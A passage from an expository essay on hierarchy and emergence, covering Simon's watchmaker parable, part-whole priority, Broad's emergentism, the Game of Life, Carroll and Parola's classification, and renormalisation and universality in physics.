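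E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + 0.01 × E(n).

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(n) = (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01.

For Tempus, n is 1,000 and the answer is about 2.3 million steps. For each of Hora's assemblies, n is 10 and the answer is about 10.6 steps, or 1,174 for all 111. Tempus therefore takes nearly 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated 4,000 times because he counted each of Hora's attempts as five steps, roughly the work lost in an interruption. But about nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten steps.

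The result depends heavily on the chance of an interruption:

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus's time compared with Hora's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 times |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 | About 2,000 times |
| 2% | 30 billion | 1,243 | About 24 million times |

Without interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster because Hora also has to join subassemblies. Stable parts are a great advantage only when something keeps disturbing the work.

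Simon applies this to evolution without assuming that anything in nature plans ahead. If some small combinations of parts are stable, they last long enough to combine into larger ones. He warns against taking the number seriously, since real molecules and cells do not assemble like watches. Some large things also need no special intermediate stages. A nylon molecule is a long chain of identical units, and it can grow one unit at a time because a chain of any length is fairly stable.

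Simon's watchmaker parable gives a good reason to expect complex things to have stable parts. But he admits that the world may look hierarchical partly because people fail to notice or understand systems organised in other ways. Even if he is right about evolution, a watch is higher than its subassemblies only in the sense that it takes longer to build.

### Control

In everyday use, a hierarchy is usually a chain of command. Each group has a boss, who answers to the boss of the larger group that contains it. Simon calls this a formal hierarchy and uses "hierarchy" more broadly, for any system whose parts have parts of their own. A diamond is a hierarchy in this sense, since it consists of atoms made of smaller particles, but nothing in it is in charge. He adds that even in a company, people influence each other in many ways outside the official chain of command.

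Howard Pattee came to the distinction between composition and control while studying how living things reliably pass on hereditary information. According to Umerez's *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective* (2016), Pattee spoke of structural and functional hierarchies.

Ranking by composition conflicts with ranking by control in an army, as it did for the sauropod and its brain. The army ranks above the general by composition, because the general is one member among perhaps 50,000. But the general ranks above all the other soldiers by control, and arguably above the whole army, which moves when the general orders it to.

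Umerez gives the example of a gene, which is a small part of a cell and so ranks below it by size and composition. But cells use genes to make the proteins that run much of their chemistry, so a gene can rank above the cell by function.

Control can also run in a circle. When blood sugar rises, the pancreas releases more insulin, which causes muscle and other tissues to take up sugar. As blood sugar falls, the pancreas releases less insulin. So the pancreas and the sugar level regulate each other. Umerez holds that levels of any kind must form at least a partial order, so the pancreas and the sugar level cannot be at different levels of control. The same problem arises for voters and a government, since voters choose the government and its laws bind them.

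In animals, the whole often does control its parts. An animal's body regulates when its cells divide and die, for example. But this control is a result of evolution and doesn't follow from having parts. A pile of sand is made of grains and is larger than any of them, but it doesn't regulate them.

### Dependence

A cell cannot exist without molecules, but most kinds of molecule can exist without cells. This suggests that smaller things are more basic than larger ones, and that the smallest things are the most basic of all. On this view, societies exist because people do, people exist because cells do, and so on down to the particles that physicists study. If more basic things rank higher, then quarks come first and societies last, which reverses the usual order.

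In *Is There a Fundamental Level?* (2003), the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer questions whether there are any smallest things. Atoms were once the best candidates for things without parts, but physicists found electrons and nuclei inside them, then protons and neutrons inside nuclei, and then quarks inside those. Experiments have found no parts in quarks or electrons, but an experiment can show only that any parts are too small or too tightly bound for it to detect. Schaffer concludes that the evidence does not settle whether the division ever stops. If it never does, there is no bottom level for everything else to depend on.

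Current physics treats quarks and electrons as having no parts, and someone who believes there are smallest things can reply that we should accept this until someone finds otherwise. But physicists could once have said the same about atoms, which turned out to have parts. This history doesn't show that quarks have parts, but it weakens the case for being sure that they don't.

In *Monism* (2010), Schaffer goes further and argues that the whole universe is prior to its parts. He accepts that tables and electrons exist but holds that they depend on the universe, roughly as the two halves of a circle depend on the circle. We get the halves by dividing the circle, and we could have divided it in countless other ways.

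One of Schaffer's arguments starts from the possibility that everything has smaller parts without end. If dependence has to stop somewhere, it could not then stop at the smallest things, because there would be none, but it could stop at the largest thing, the universe. The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that dependence must stop somewhere, although Schaffer had earlier taken seriously the idea that it might not. The second is that there must be a largest thing. Einar Bohn disputes this in *Must There Be a Top Level?* (2009), arguing that everything could be part of something larger, just as everything could have smaller parts.

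Another argument comes from quantum physics. Physicists can prepare two electrons so that measuring the spin of either one, in any direction, gives "up" or "down" with equal chances, but measuring both in the same direction always gives opposite results. They can also prepare a pair in which each electron alone behaves exactly the same way, but the two results always agree when both are measured in the same direction, for some directions. A complete list of facts about each electron by itself would not tell us which pair we had. Physicists call such pairs entangled. Schaffer argues that the universe is probably one huge entangled system, so facts about its separate parts would leave out something about the whole.

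Entanglement is strong evidence against the view that the properties and positions of separate particles fix everything else. It is weaker evidence that the universe as a whole is more basic than its parts. Someone who thinks particles are basic can treat entanglement as a further basic relation between them. The particles and their relations would then still account for the whole, although the list of basic relations would be longer than expected before quantum physics.

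Even if Schaffer is right that the universe is more basic than its parts, it doesn't follow that larger things are more basic in general. A galaxy would depend on the universe just as a quark does, and his conclusion leaves open whether a society is prior to its members.

### Where the orderings agree

P2P Foundation's *Hierarchy Theory* lists five criteria for placing one level above another: the higher level provides the lower one's context, constrains it, changes more slowly, has stronger bonds, or contains it. These criteria often go together, but sometimes only one or a few apply. The bond criterion fits poorly with Simon's examples from chemistry, in which the strongest bonds are inside the smallest things.

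The table below applies this section's orderings to five pairs. "More basic" means prior in the sense Schaffer discusses, so people's need for sunlight does not make the Sun more basic than society.

| Pair | Higher by composition | Larger | Slower to change | In control | More basic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gene and its cell | Cell | Cell | Depends on the process | Each affects the other | Gene, if parts come first |
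| A general and the army | Army | Army | Army, usually | General | General, if parts come first |
| The Sun and human society | Neither | Sun | Sun, for most processes | Neither | Neither |
| *Thiomargarita magnifica* and a tiny wasp | Neither | Bacterium | Depends on the process | Neither | Neither |
| An electron and the universe | Universe | Universe | Universe, for most processes | Neither | Electron, if parts come first; universe, if Schaffer is right |

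## When a whole has properties that its parts cannot account for

People often say that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, makes this saying exact by working out when a whole is only a sum. A property of a whole is a mere sum if it meets four conditions:

1. It stays the same when we rearrange the parts or swap them for equivalent ones.
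2. Adding or removing parts changes only its amount.
3. It stays the same when we split the whole into groups of parts and put the groups back together.
4. The parts do not help or hinder each other in producing it.

The stones in a pile of gravel fully account for its mass. Shuffling them, or swapping one for another of equal mass, leaves the total unchanged. Adding a one-kilogram stone increases it by one kilogram. If we divide the pile into two heaps and weigh them separately, their masses add up to that of the original pile.

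A resistor limits electric current, and its resistance in ohms is the number of volts it takes to push one ampere through it. Two 10-ohm resistors have a total resistance of 20 ohms if we connect them end to end, in series, but 5 ohms if we connect them side by side, in parallel. The total therefore depends on how we connect the parts as well as on what the parts are like.

Anyone who knows how a single 10-ohm resistor behaves can work out the resistance of two of them connected in series or in parallel. In series, the same current flows through both resistors. A current of one ampere requires 10 volts across each, or 20 volts in all, so the total resistance is 20 ohms. In parallel, both resistors receive the same voltage. Ten volts produces one ampere in each, or two amperes in all, so the total resistance is 10 divided by 2, or 5 ohms. Facts about the parts and their relations completely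 explain the resistance of the pair, so a property of a whole can differ from the sum of its parts' properties and still be reducible.

Wimsatt makes the same point with an oscillator, a circuit in which current swings back and forth. A coil with an inductance L of 1 millihenry, connected to a capacitor with a capacitance C of 1 microfarad, oscillates about 5,000 times a second. Neither part oscillates alone, but engineers can calculate the frequency from the formula 1/(2π√(LC)). Wimsatt still calls the oscillation emergent, because he uses the word for any property that fails at least one of his four conditions. In *Aggregativity* (1997) he argues that most scientists also call a property emergent when it depends on how the parts are organised.

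In that sense, almost everything is emergent. Half a litre of water mixed with half a litre of pure alcohol makes only about 0.96 litres. The four subunits of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately.

Mass itself passes the test for a mere sum only approximately, because parts lose some mass as energy when they bind together. The loss is too small to notice in gravel, but a helium nucleus has about 0.8% less mass than its two protons and two neutrons have separately. A proton, by contrast, has far more mass than its three quarks, whose masses add up to only about 1% of the total. Most of the rest comes from the energy of the quarks and of the field that binds them. The step from quarks to protons therefore fails the test, even though physicists have calculated the proton's mass from the theory of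 quarks to within a few per cent.

Wimsatt also warns that people mistake properties for sums by considering too few arrangements. Someone who had only connected resistors in series would think that resistances always add. Similarly, a signal that passes through one amplifier that doubles it and another that triples it comes out six times as strong, in either order. But if the doubling amplifier can't put out more than 10 volts, the order can matter. A 4-volt signal comes out at 24 volts if it goes through the doubling amplifier first, but at 10 volts if it goes through the tripling amplifier first.

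### Mill and Broad

John Stuart Mill drew a related distinction in 1843, but he applied it to laws. *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*, starts with causes that have the same effects together as they would separately. If one force pushes a ball north and another pushes it east, the ball ends up where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. Parallel resistors also follow this principle if we add currents instead of resistances, since each resistor passes the same current as it would alone.

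Mill thought that when hydrogen and oxygen combine chemically, they lose their separate properties and form water, which has new ones. He called the laws governing such results heteropathic, meaning that they are not made up of the laws the causes follow when acting separately. Heteropathic laws replace only some of the old ones. For example, the weight of a compound or a living body is still the sum of the weights of its elements.

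Mill thought that some heteropathic laws might be deducible, and he hoped that chemists would one day find general rules linking the properties of compounds to those of their elements. But he thought that the laws of life would never follow from the laws of a body's ingredients alone. A tongue consists of substances such as gelatine and fibrin, and he argued that we could never deduce from knowledge of those substances that a tongue can taste. He reasoned that a conclusion cannot contain a basic fact that is missing from the premises.

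Even when none of the parts has a property, it can sometimes be deduced that the whole will have it from the parts and how they are connected. Neither a coil nor a capacitor oscillates on its own, but engineers can deduce that a circuit connecting them will. Biologists can also explain how proteins on the tongue detect sugar. It is less clear whether they could explain what sugar tastes like, and Broad treated that question separately from questions about chemistry.

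Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, contrasts emergence with an ideal he calls pure mechanism. A purely mechanical world would contain one kind of stuff, which could change only by moving. One law would describe how any two particles affect each other, and one rule would combine these effects for larger groups. Particles that attract each other under Newton's law of gravity come close to this ideal. Broad notes that biologists who call themselves mechanists usually make the much weaker claim that a living body's behaviour follows from its structure and the laws its materials obey in non-living things.

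The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Broad's definition of emergence. Suppose A, B and C make up a whole with a particular arrangement. A property of that whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of A, B and C separately and in wholes with other arrangements. Broad adds that the parts and their arrangement completely determine the property, so any whole with the same parts in the same arrangement has it too. The combined resistance of two resistors is not emergent in this sense, because we can deduce it from how each resistor behaves alone and how currents add up in other circuits.

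Broad thinks parts can determine a property that nobody could deduce from them, because nature contains basic laws, which he calls trans-ordinal, that link the properties of a whole to those of its parts. We could discover such a law only by observing wholes of the kind it covers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), in the online notebook *Emergent Properties*, doubts there is room for this view. If a whole's properties supervene on those of its parts, then they are a function of the parts' properties, and Shalizi thinks this is all that reductionists ask for. But a function can be an arbitrary list, such as a table that gives a smell for every molecule without following any rule that would let a chemist predict the next entry.

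Broad's example was the smell of ammonia. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and see the smallest structures. As Closer to Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors* recounts, the archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia but not its smell. It could work out how ammonia affects the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it, but Broad thought the archangel would have to smell ammonia, or hear about the smell from someone else, to know what the smell was like.

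Broad also suspected that the ordinary chemical behaviour of compounds was emergent, though he was much less sure of this. According to Vintiadis's survey *Emergence*, he accepted that a successful reduction would prove him wrong. A reduction soon followed, after Erwin Schrödinger published his equation for the behaviour of electrons in 1926. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum theory to calculate why two hydrogen atoms bond. Their rough method gave about two-thirds of the measured strength of the bond, and in 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge came within about 1%. The equation has no special term for molecules and also applies to single atoms, so this was the kind of deduction that Broad had thought might be impossible. Molecular biology later weakened similar claims that life is emergent.

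The emergentists were right that nobody could deduce chemistry from the physics of 1900, which implied that electrons would spiral into the nucleus. But a better theory of the parts later solved the problem without any new law for wholes. So a property may seem irreducible only because our theory of the parts is incomplete. Shalizi concludes that we can never establish that a property is irreducible, only that attempts to deduce it have failed so far.

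### Deduction by simulation

The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a weaker kind of emergence in 1997. He called a property of a whole weakly emergent if we can derive it from the parts and their rules, but only by simulating the system step by step. The weather a week from now may be an example, since forecasters have no formula that skips the days in between.

A standard illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. All cells update at the same time.

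These rules don't mention movement, and no cell ever moves. But one pattern of five live cells, called a glider, travels across the grid:

```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
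```

After four steps the glider's original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. Most of the cells live at step 4 were not live at step 0, so the glider can outlast its parts, as a tornado outlasts any speck of dust in it.

Simulating four steps shows that a lone glider moves one cell down and one to the right. We can then predict, without further simulation, that it will move 100 cells down and 100 to the right in 400 steps. Other patterns don't offer such a shortcut. The R-pentomino also starts with five live cells, but it takes 1,103 steps to settle into stable shapes and simple repeating ones, and it sends out six gliders along the way. People learned this by running the pattern. So Bedau's definition fits the history of the R-pentomino better than it fits the path of a single glider.

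A shortcut that we haven't found may exist for the R-pentomino too, or for any other particular pattern, but no shortcut works for all of them. Mathematicians have proved that patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any calculation that a computer can. It follows that no single method can tell us, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

### Two routes to the same result

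Gliders also show what makes a large-scale description useful. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that groups many detailed states together. For a grid that contains only a glider moving down and to the right, we could record only the glider's position. To predict its position four steps later, we can update every cell four times and then look for the glider, or we can move its recorded position one cell down and one cell to the right, and both methods give the same answer.

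Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, make this agreement the core of their definition of emergence. Let *a* be a detailed state, let E be the rule that moves detailed states forward in time, and let Φ be the coarse-graining. The large-scale description emerges if it has its own rule, F, such that

Φ(E(*a*)) = F(Φ(*a*)).

The left side means "evolve, then coarse-grain", and the right side means "coarse-grain, then evolve". The two sides may agree only approximately, or only under certain conditions. For example, the rule for a glider's position stops working when the glider hits something.

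Most ways of discarding detail fail this test. Suppose we record only the number of live cells. A glider has five at every step, but five live cells scattered far apart all die at the next step. A count of five can therefore be followed by five or zero, and no rule based on the count alone can be right in both cases. Still, many large-scale descriptions of nature work, and in physics, Philip Anderson and the theory of renormalisation partly explain why.

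Carroll and Parola want to classify emergence without asking whether anyone finds a result surprising. They distinguish these types:

| Type | How the large-scale description relates to the detailed one | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, featureless | It is a coarse-graining that works without dividing anything into parts | Classical physics as an approximation to quantum physics |
| 1a, direct | Each large thing consists of a local group of parts, and a short formula links the two descriptions | The Earth's orbit, which depends on the average position of its matter |
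| 1b, incompressible | Each large thing consists of a local group of parts, but linking the two descriptions takes something close to a full list of cases | A glider |
| 2, nonlocal | Large things depend on widely scattered parts, or seem to affect each other at a distance | A treaty between countries |
| 3, augmented | It includes new variables that the states of the parts do not fix | No confirmed case |

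Types 0, 1 and 2 are forms of weak emergence, because the detailed state determines everything in the large-scale description. Type 2 is common in everyday life. When a car brakes suddenly, a passenger feels the acceleration change. We can't calculate that change from the passenger's present state alone, but we could from the states of the passenger, the driver, the car and the road together.

The line between Types 1a and 1b is less convincing. Carroll and Parola measure the complexity of a coarse-graining by the length of the shortest computer program that carries it out. They say that we can't define a glider much more briefly than by listing its cells. But the list is only five cells in a few different shapes, so a program that finds gliders could be very short. The length of the program is also a poor guide to how hard the future is to predict. A short program can count live cells, but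 to find how many an R-pentomino leaves after 1,103 steps, we first have to work through all those steps.

Type 3 is supposed to capture strong emergence, but it doesn't match Broad's account. In Type 3, the whole could be in different states while its parts were in exactly the same state. Broad thought that the parts completely determine an emergent property, but that it can't be deduced from them. So the smell of ammonia, as he understood it, doesn't fit easily into the classification.

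### Molecular structure

The philosopher Robin Hendry argues that chemistry may contain strong emergence. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether are both made of two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. If we list all the nuclei and electrons in each molecule and write down the forces between them, we get the same quantum equation for both. But the atoms are connected differently, and ethanol boils at 78 °C while dimethyl ether boils at −24 °C.

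Chemists who calculate the properties of ethanol usually begin by holding the nuclei in place and then solve the Schrödinger equation for the electrons alone. Hendry objects that this assumes the molecule's structure instead of deriving it. The full equation has no preferred direction, and neither does its lowest-energy solution for an isolated molecule, so that solution doesn't give the molecule a fixed shape pointing in any direction. Hendry suggests that the structure of the whole molecule may restrict how its parts behave in ways that the equation for the parts doesn't determine.

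One reply is that the same equation can have many solutions. Under Newton's law of gravity, one comet can orbit the Sun and another can fly past it once, depending on how each started. Similarly, chemists can calculate the energy of many arrangements of the same nuclei. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are both low-energy arrangements with a large energy barrier between them, so a molecule that starts as one normally stays that way.

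Treating the nuclei as fixed also makes physical sense, because even the lightest nucleus is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron, so electrons adjust very quickly when nuclei move. For small molecules such as hydrogen, physicists can drop this approximation and still match experiments extremely well.

These replies don't fully explain why a molecule has a definite shape. Part of the answer is that other molecules and light constantly disturb it, which makes it behave more like an ordinary object with a shape. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough, but the same question arises for tables and measuring instruments. Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert have argued that the puzzle about molecular structure is just the general problem of quantum measurement. If they are right, the puzzle gives no special support to the idea that molecules have new powers. Hendry can fairly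 answer that nobody has derived the structure of most molecules from the full equation. But chemists made good predictions about molecules long before they could do calculations for hydrogen without treating its nuclei as fixed, so a missing derivation is weak evidence for a new law.

### Consciousness

David Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. Vintiadis reports that Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if lower-level facts systematically determine it, but nobody could deduce the truths about it from those facts, even in principle. If consciousness is strongly emergent, new basic laws would have to connect brains with experiences, much as Broad's trans-ordinal laws connect ammonia with its smell.

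Chalmers supports this with two thought experiments. A scientist who could not see colours might know every physical fact about how people see red and still not know what red looks like. We also seem able to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has experiences. Chalmers concludes that the physical facts don't logically guarantee the experiences.

Reductionists can point out that people once said similar things about chemistry. Chalmers has a good answer, which is that Heitler and London explained how atoms behave, while an explanation of how a brain behaves may leave open why it feels like anything to have one. But neither thought experiment settles the matter. The scientist who first sees red may gain a new ability, such as recognising red, or a new way of thinking about a fact already known. And what we can imagine may not be possible. Someone who didn't know what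 water was could imagine it without hydrogen, even though water without hydrogen is impossible.

Carroll and Parola raise a different objection, from physics. Brains consist of particles such as electrons and quarks. Quantum field theory, the current theory of these particles, describes their behaviour very accurately and gives predictions for any arrangement of them. If consciousness has new powers to move the body, some of these predictions must be wrong inside brains. Carroll and Parola think this is conceivable but see no reason in physics to expect it.

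Chalmers can avoid this objection because his definition doesn't require new powers. Experiences could follow from brain states by extra laws and have no effect on any particle. Every prediction of physics would then be correct, and Broad's archangel could still fail to deduce the smell of ammonia. A serious drawback of this view is that the pain of touching a hot stove would not make anyone pull their hand away, and conscious experience would play no part in causing Chalmers to write about it. Chalmers leaves open whether consciousness has effects.

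Someone who wants consciousness to have effects can say that they appear only in large, complicated systems. Particle physicists usually study a few particles at a time, so their experiments might miss such effects. Carroll and Parola show how this could work. In simplified form, their rule is

next state of a particle = its own behaviour + ordinary interactions + σ × new effect.

The number σ is zero in experiments with a few particles but might be nonzero in a brain. In that case, the physics we know would be wrong about the particles in a brain, even though it is accurate wherever physicists have tested it thoroughly.

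This version is coherent, but it has to fit much other evidence. For example, a new effect can't violate conservation of energy by more than experiments allow. Around 1900, Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days at a time. They found that the energy in the volunteers' food matched, to well within 1%, the energy their bodies used and gave off. This doesn't rule out a new influence that only redirects energy, but nobody has found one.

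Even if electrons did behave differently in brains, people might disagree about whether this was strong emergence. If the effect depended only on how particles were arranged, Carroll and Parola would classify it as weak emergence, Type 2. They would say that our theory of particles had been incomplete and add the effect to it. Broad would have called the same effect emergent, because nobody could have learned about it by studying electrons outside brains. Carroll and Parola would call the effect strongly emergent only if it involved new variables that the particles don't fix, as in Type 3. Kim's exclusion argument also gives a reason to doubt that higher-level causes contribute anything if physical causes are already sufficient.

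### Does the word explain anything?

Some critics think the whole discussion rests on an empty word. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, complains that people say "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as though this explained intelligence, even though it doesn't let them make any new predictions about minds. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", to see whether the sentence tells us any less. He doesn't object to saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, and physicists can explain in detail how.

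In *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, Heil argues that people mistake gaps in their explanations for gaps in reality. He also compares emergence with causation. Philosophers disagree about what causation is, but they can test their theories against examples that almost everyone accepts, whereas Heil thinks rival accounts of emergence seem to describe entirely different things. He sets consciousness aside, so his criticism doesn't directly address the case that Chalmers thinks is strongest.

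Defenders of emergence use the word to say what sort of explanation to look for, and they can agree that it is not itself an explanation. A traffic jam can form because a crash has closed two lanes, but jams can also form on an open road when one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and so on down the line. Someone who calls the second kind of jam emergent is saying that we should look for its explanation in how drivers react to each other, not in an obstacle ahead. A traffic engineer would still have to work out how hard the drivers brake and how long the jam will last.

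Yudkowsky also objects that the usual definition of emergence fits everything larger than a quark. This is a fair complaint about loose definitions, and it nearly applies to Wimsatt's, but not every definition is that broad. Bedau's excludes anything we can predict with a simple formula, and Carroll and Parola's excludes any description that doesn't contain enough information to predict how it will change, such as the number of live cells in the Game of Life.

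Heil is right that these definitions pick out different things. They share a starting point, which Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, describes as dependence on lower-level things combined with some independence from them. But this description is too broad to show whether a writer means that a property is hard to calculate or that it needs a new law of nature. Strong emergence is particularly easy to confuse with a lack of knowledge, because a property that nobody can yet explain looks the same as one that nobody could ever explain.

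Shalizi suggests a definition of emergence that scientists could test with measurements. One set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other set and we can predict it more efficiently, which means getting more accurate predictions for the amount of information we have to track. Shalizi has proved that the temperature and pressure of a simple gas meet this condition relative to its atoms. On this definition, calling variables emergent is a claim about how efficiently we can predict them, and it gives us no reason to think that the gas has powers that its atoms and their interactions don't explain.

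## Why large-scale laws can ignore small-scale detail

An engineer designing a boiler needs to know the temperature and pressure of the steam, but not where any molecule is. Averaging is part of the reason. Temperature depends on the average energy of the molecules' motion, and Rizi's *What is emergence, after all?* (2026) gives the random variation in temperature as about 1/√N of its value, where N is the number of molecules. That is 10% for 100 molecules, but less than one part in a hundred billion for a litre of air.

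Averaging works well for a gas because its molecules move almost independently. In a magnet or a crystal, the parts hold each other in place, so their deviations can add up instead of cancelling out.

Philip Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, drew a general lesson from such materials. He accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including our brains, but denied that this makes every other science an application of particle physics. Even if we can reduce everything to simple laws, we may not be able to work out from those laws how everything behaves. For example, some metals carry electric current without resistance when they are very cold. Physicists knew all the laws they needed to explain this about 30 years before anyone did.

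The delay is good evidence that rebuilding large-scale behavior from basic laws is hard for people, but not that the laws leave anything out, because the successful explanation used the known laws of electrons. Anderson's claim is mostly about what scientists have to do. They need new concepts at each stage, from particles to solids to chemistry to biology, and he thought that finding these takes as much creativity as finding the basic laws.

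### Broken symmetry

Anderson's main example of a new concept is broken symmetry. A law has a symmetry if some change, such as swapping left and right, leaves it unchanged.

An ammonia molecule is a low pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen end has a slight negative charge and the hydrogen end a slight positive one. But the laws that govern the molecule are the same whether the pyramid points up or down. As a student, Anderson learned that a quantum system whose state doesn't change over time must be as symmetrical as its laws, so it can't have a negative end and a positive end.

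The solution is that the pyramid doesn't last. The nitrogen atom can tunnel through the triangle of hydrogens, crossing a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. This turns the molecule inside out tens of billions of times a second. The state that doesn't change over time is an equal combination of both pyramids, so its charges balance.

Anderson is right that heavier molecules of this shape turn inside out more slowly, but his rate for phosphine, which has phosphorus in place of nitrogen, is far too high. He puts it at a tenth of the rate for ammonia. Phosphine's barrier to turning inside out is about six times as high as ammonia's, and chemists long searched for evidence of it happening without finding any. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and comes in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. When chemists make sugar from simple ingredients, they normally get equal amounts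 of both, as the symmetry of the laws suggests. But each molecule keeps the form it has, and living things make only one of the two, so Anderson describes the symmetry as "not repealed, but broken".

Some crystals have a positive end and a negative end. A crystal with its ends reversed would have exactly the same energy, but so many atoms would have to shift together that we could wait for the age of the universe without seeing a crystal reverse by chance. The laws of physics allow both directions, and which one a crystal has depends on small disturbances while it forms.

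Broken symmetry also explains why solids are rigid. The atoms in a steel rod have the least energy when they keep fixed places relative to each other, so pushing one end of the rod moves the other end. We can then describe the rod's position and orientation with six numbers, three for each, instead of three for every atom. The atoms still follow the same laws, so this is weak emergence.

### A row of magnetic spins

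Physicists use renormalisation to find out which details matter at larger scales. They remove some small-scale detail from a description, adjust what remains so that it gives the same large-scale predictions, and repeat.

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising model, a row of magnetic spins. Each spin s is either +1 (up) or −1 (down), and neighbours have less energy when they agree. The coupling K is the strength of this effect divided by the temperature, so a colder row has a larger K. The probability of any arrangement is proportional to e^(KA), where A is the number of neighbouring pairs that agree minus the number that disagree.

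Take three spins in a row, s₁, s₂ and s₃. To remove the middle one, we add up the contributions from its two possible values:

e^(K(s₁ + s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₃)) = 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃)).

Here cosh x is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. The total is 2 cosh 2K if the outer spins agree and 2 if they disagree, because s₁ + s₃ is then zero. The middle spin therefore makes the outer spins cosh 2K times as likely to agree as to disagree.

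If s₁ and s₃ were direct neighbours with coupling K′, this factor would be e^(2K′). Setting the two factors equal gives

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

We can remove every second spin in this way. The new row has half as many spins and a new coupling, and it gives exactly the same probabilities for the spins that remain. If we start with K = 1 and repeat the step, we get these results:

| Original distance between remaining neighbours | Coupling | Chance that they agree |
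| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 51% |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 50.01% |

Spins 32 places apart are almost independent. Order extends further in a colder row, and with K = 10, spins tend to point the same way over a couple of hundred million places. But each step makes K smaller, so at any temperature above absolute zero the row loses its order over a long enough distance. The energy needed to break the order also shows this. Reversing every spin to the right of some point leaves only one pair of neighbours that point in opposite directions, so it takes the same small amount of energy however many spins are reversed.

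In a square grid, reversing a patch of spins creates mismatched neighbors along its edge. Reversing a larger patch takes more energy, so a cold grid can stay ordered. Removing spins from a grid also creates couplings between more distant spins, which physicists usually have to approximate. But an exact solution by Lars Onsager shows that the grid becomes ordered when K reaches about 0.44. Above that value, the grid looks more ordered as we zoom out, and below it, the grid looks less ordered. At that value, called the critical point, the grid looks much the same at every scale, with patches of up spins inside patches of down spins inside larger patches of up spins.

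### Why fluids behave like magnets

Near a critical point, zooming out removes most of the differences between materials, an effect physicists call universality. Suppose spins in one magnet affect only their nearest neighbours, while spins in another also affect the next-nearest ones. The extra influence changes the critical temperature. But once we allow for that, the remaining difference between the two magnets shrinks each time we zoom out, until they have nearly the same description.

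Fluids provide some of the best evidence for it. A sealed container can hold liquid water and water vapour together, with different densities. As the temperature rises towards 374 °C, the two densities approach each other, and above that temperature there is only one fluid. Carbon dioxide does the same at 31 °C. In both cases, if T is the temperature measured from absolute zero and Tc is its critical value, the difference in density near the critical point is proportional to

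((Tc − T) / Tc)^β.

The magnetisation of a magnet, meaning how strongly its spins favour one direction, follows the same formula. The exponent β determines how fast the difference disappears. Moving ten times closer to the critical temperature makes the difference about 2.1 times smaller if β is 0.33, and about 3.2 times smaller if β is 0.5.

The philosopher Robert Batterman's *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017) gives values that the physicist Leo Kadanoff collected in 1971. ("RG" is short for "renormalisation group", the method's usual name.) The table compares them with later values.

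| System | β in the 1971 data | β in later work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide and xenon, measured | 0.35 | About 0.325 |
| Three-dimensional Ising magnet, computed | 0.315 | 0.326 |
| Two-dimensional Ising magnet, computed | 0.125 | 0.125 (exact) |
| Theory that replaces each spin's neighbours with their average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As the measured value for fluids and the computed value for three-dimensional magnets became more accurate, they moved closer together, which is strong evidence that the match is not a coincidence. The last row shows that simple averaging gives the wrong value here, because it ignores the smaller patches inside larger ones.

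The exponent depends mainly on the number of dimensions and the kind of symmetry that breaks. Magnets match ordinary fluids only if their spins line up along a single axis. Superfluid helium, which flows without friction, belongs to a different class, with an exponent of about 0.35, because its order involves an angle instead of a choice between two directions. Batterman puts it in the same class as ordinary fluids because its measured exponent of 0.359 was close to theirs.

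A very simple model can therefore give accurate results for a complicated material. As *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) explains, the model only has to belong to the right universality class. But universality covers only some facts about a material. Explaining why water's critical temperature is 343 degrees higher than carbon dioxide's still requires studying the forces between the molecules.

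### Properties that no general method can derive

Renormalisation shows that we can often describe large-scale behaviour without knowing the small-scale details. Some physicists go further and argue that we could not always derive that behaviour even if we knew every detail.

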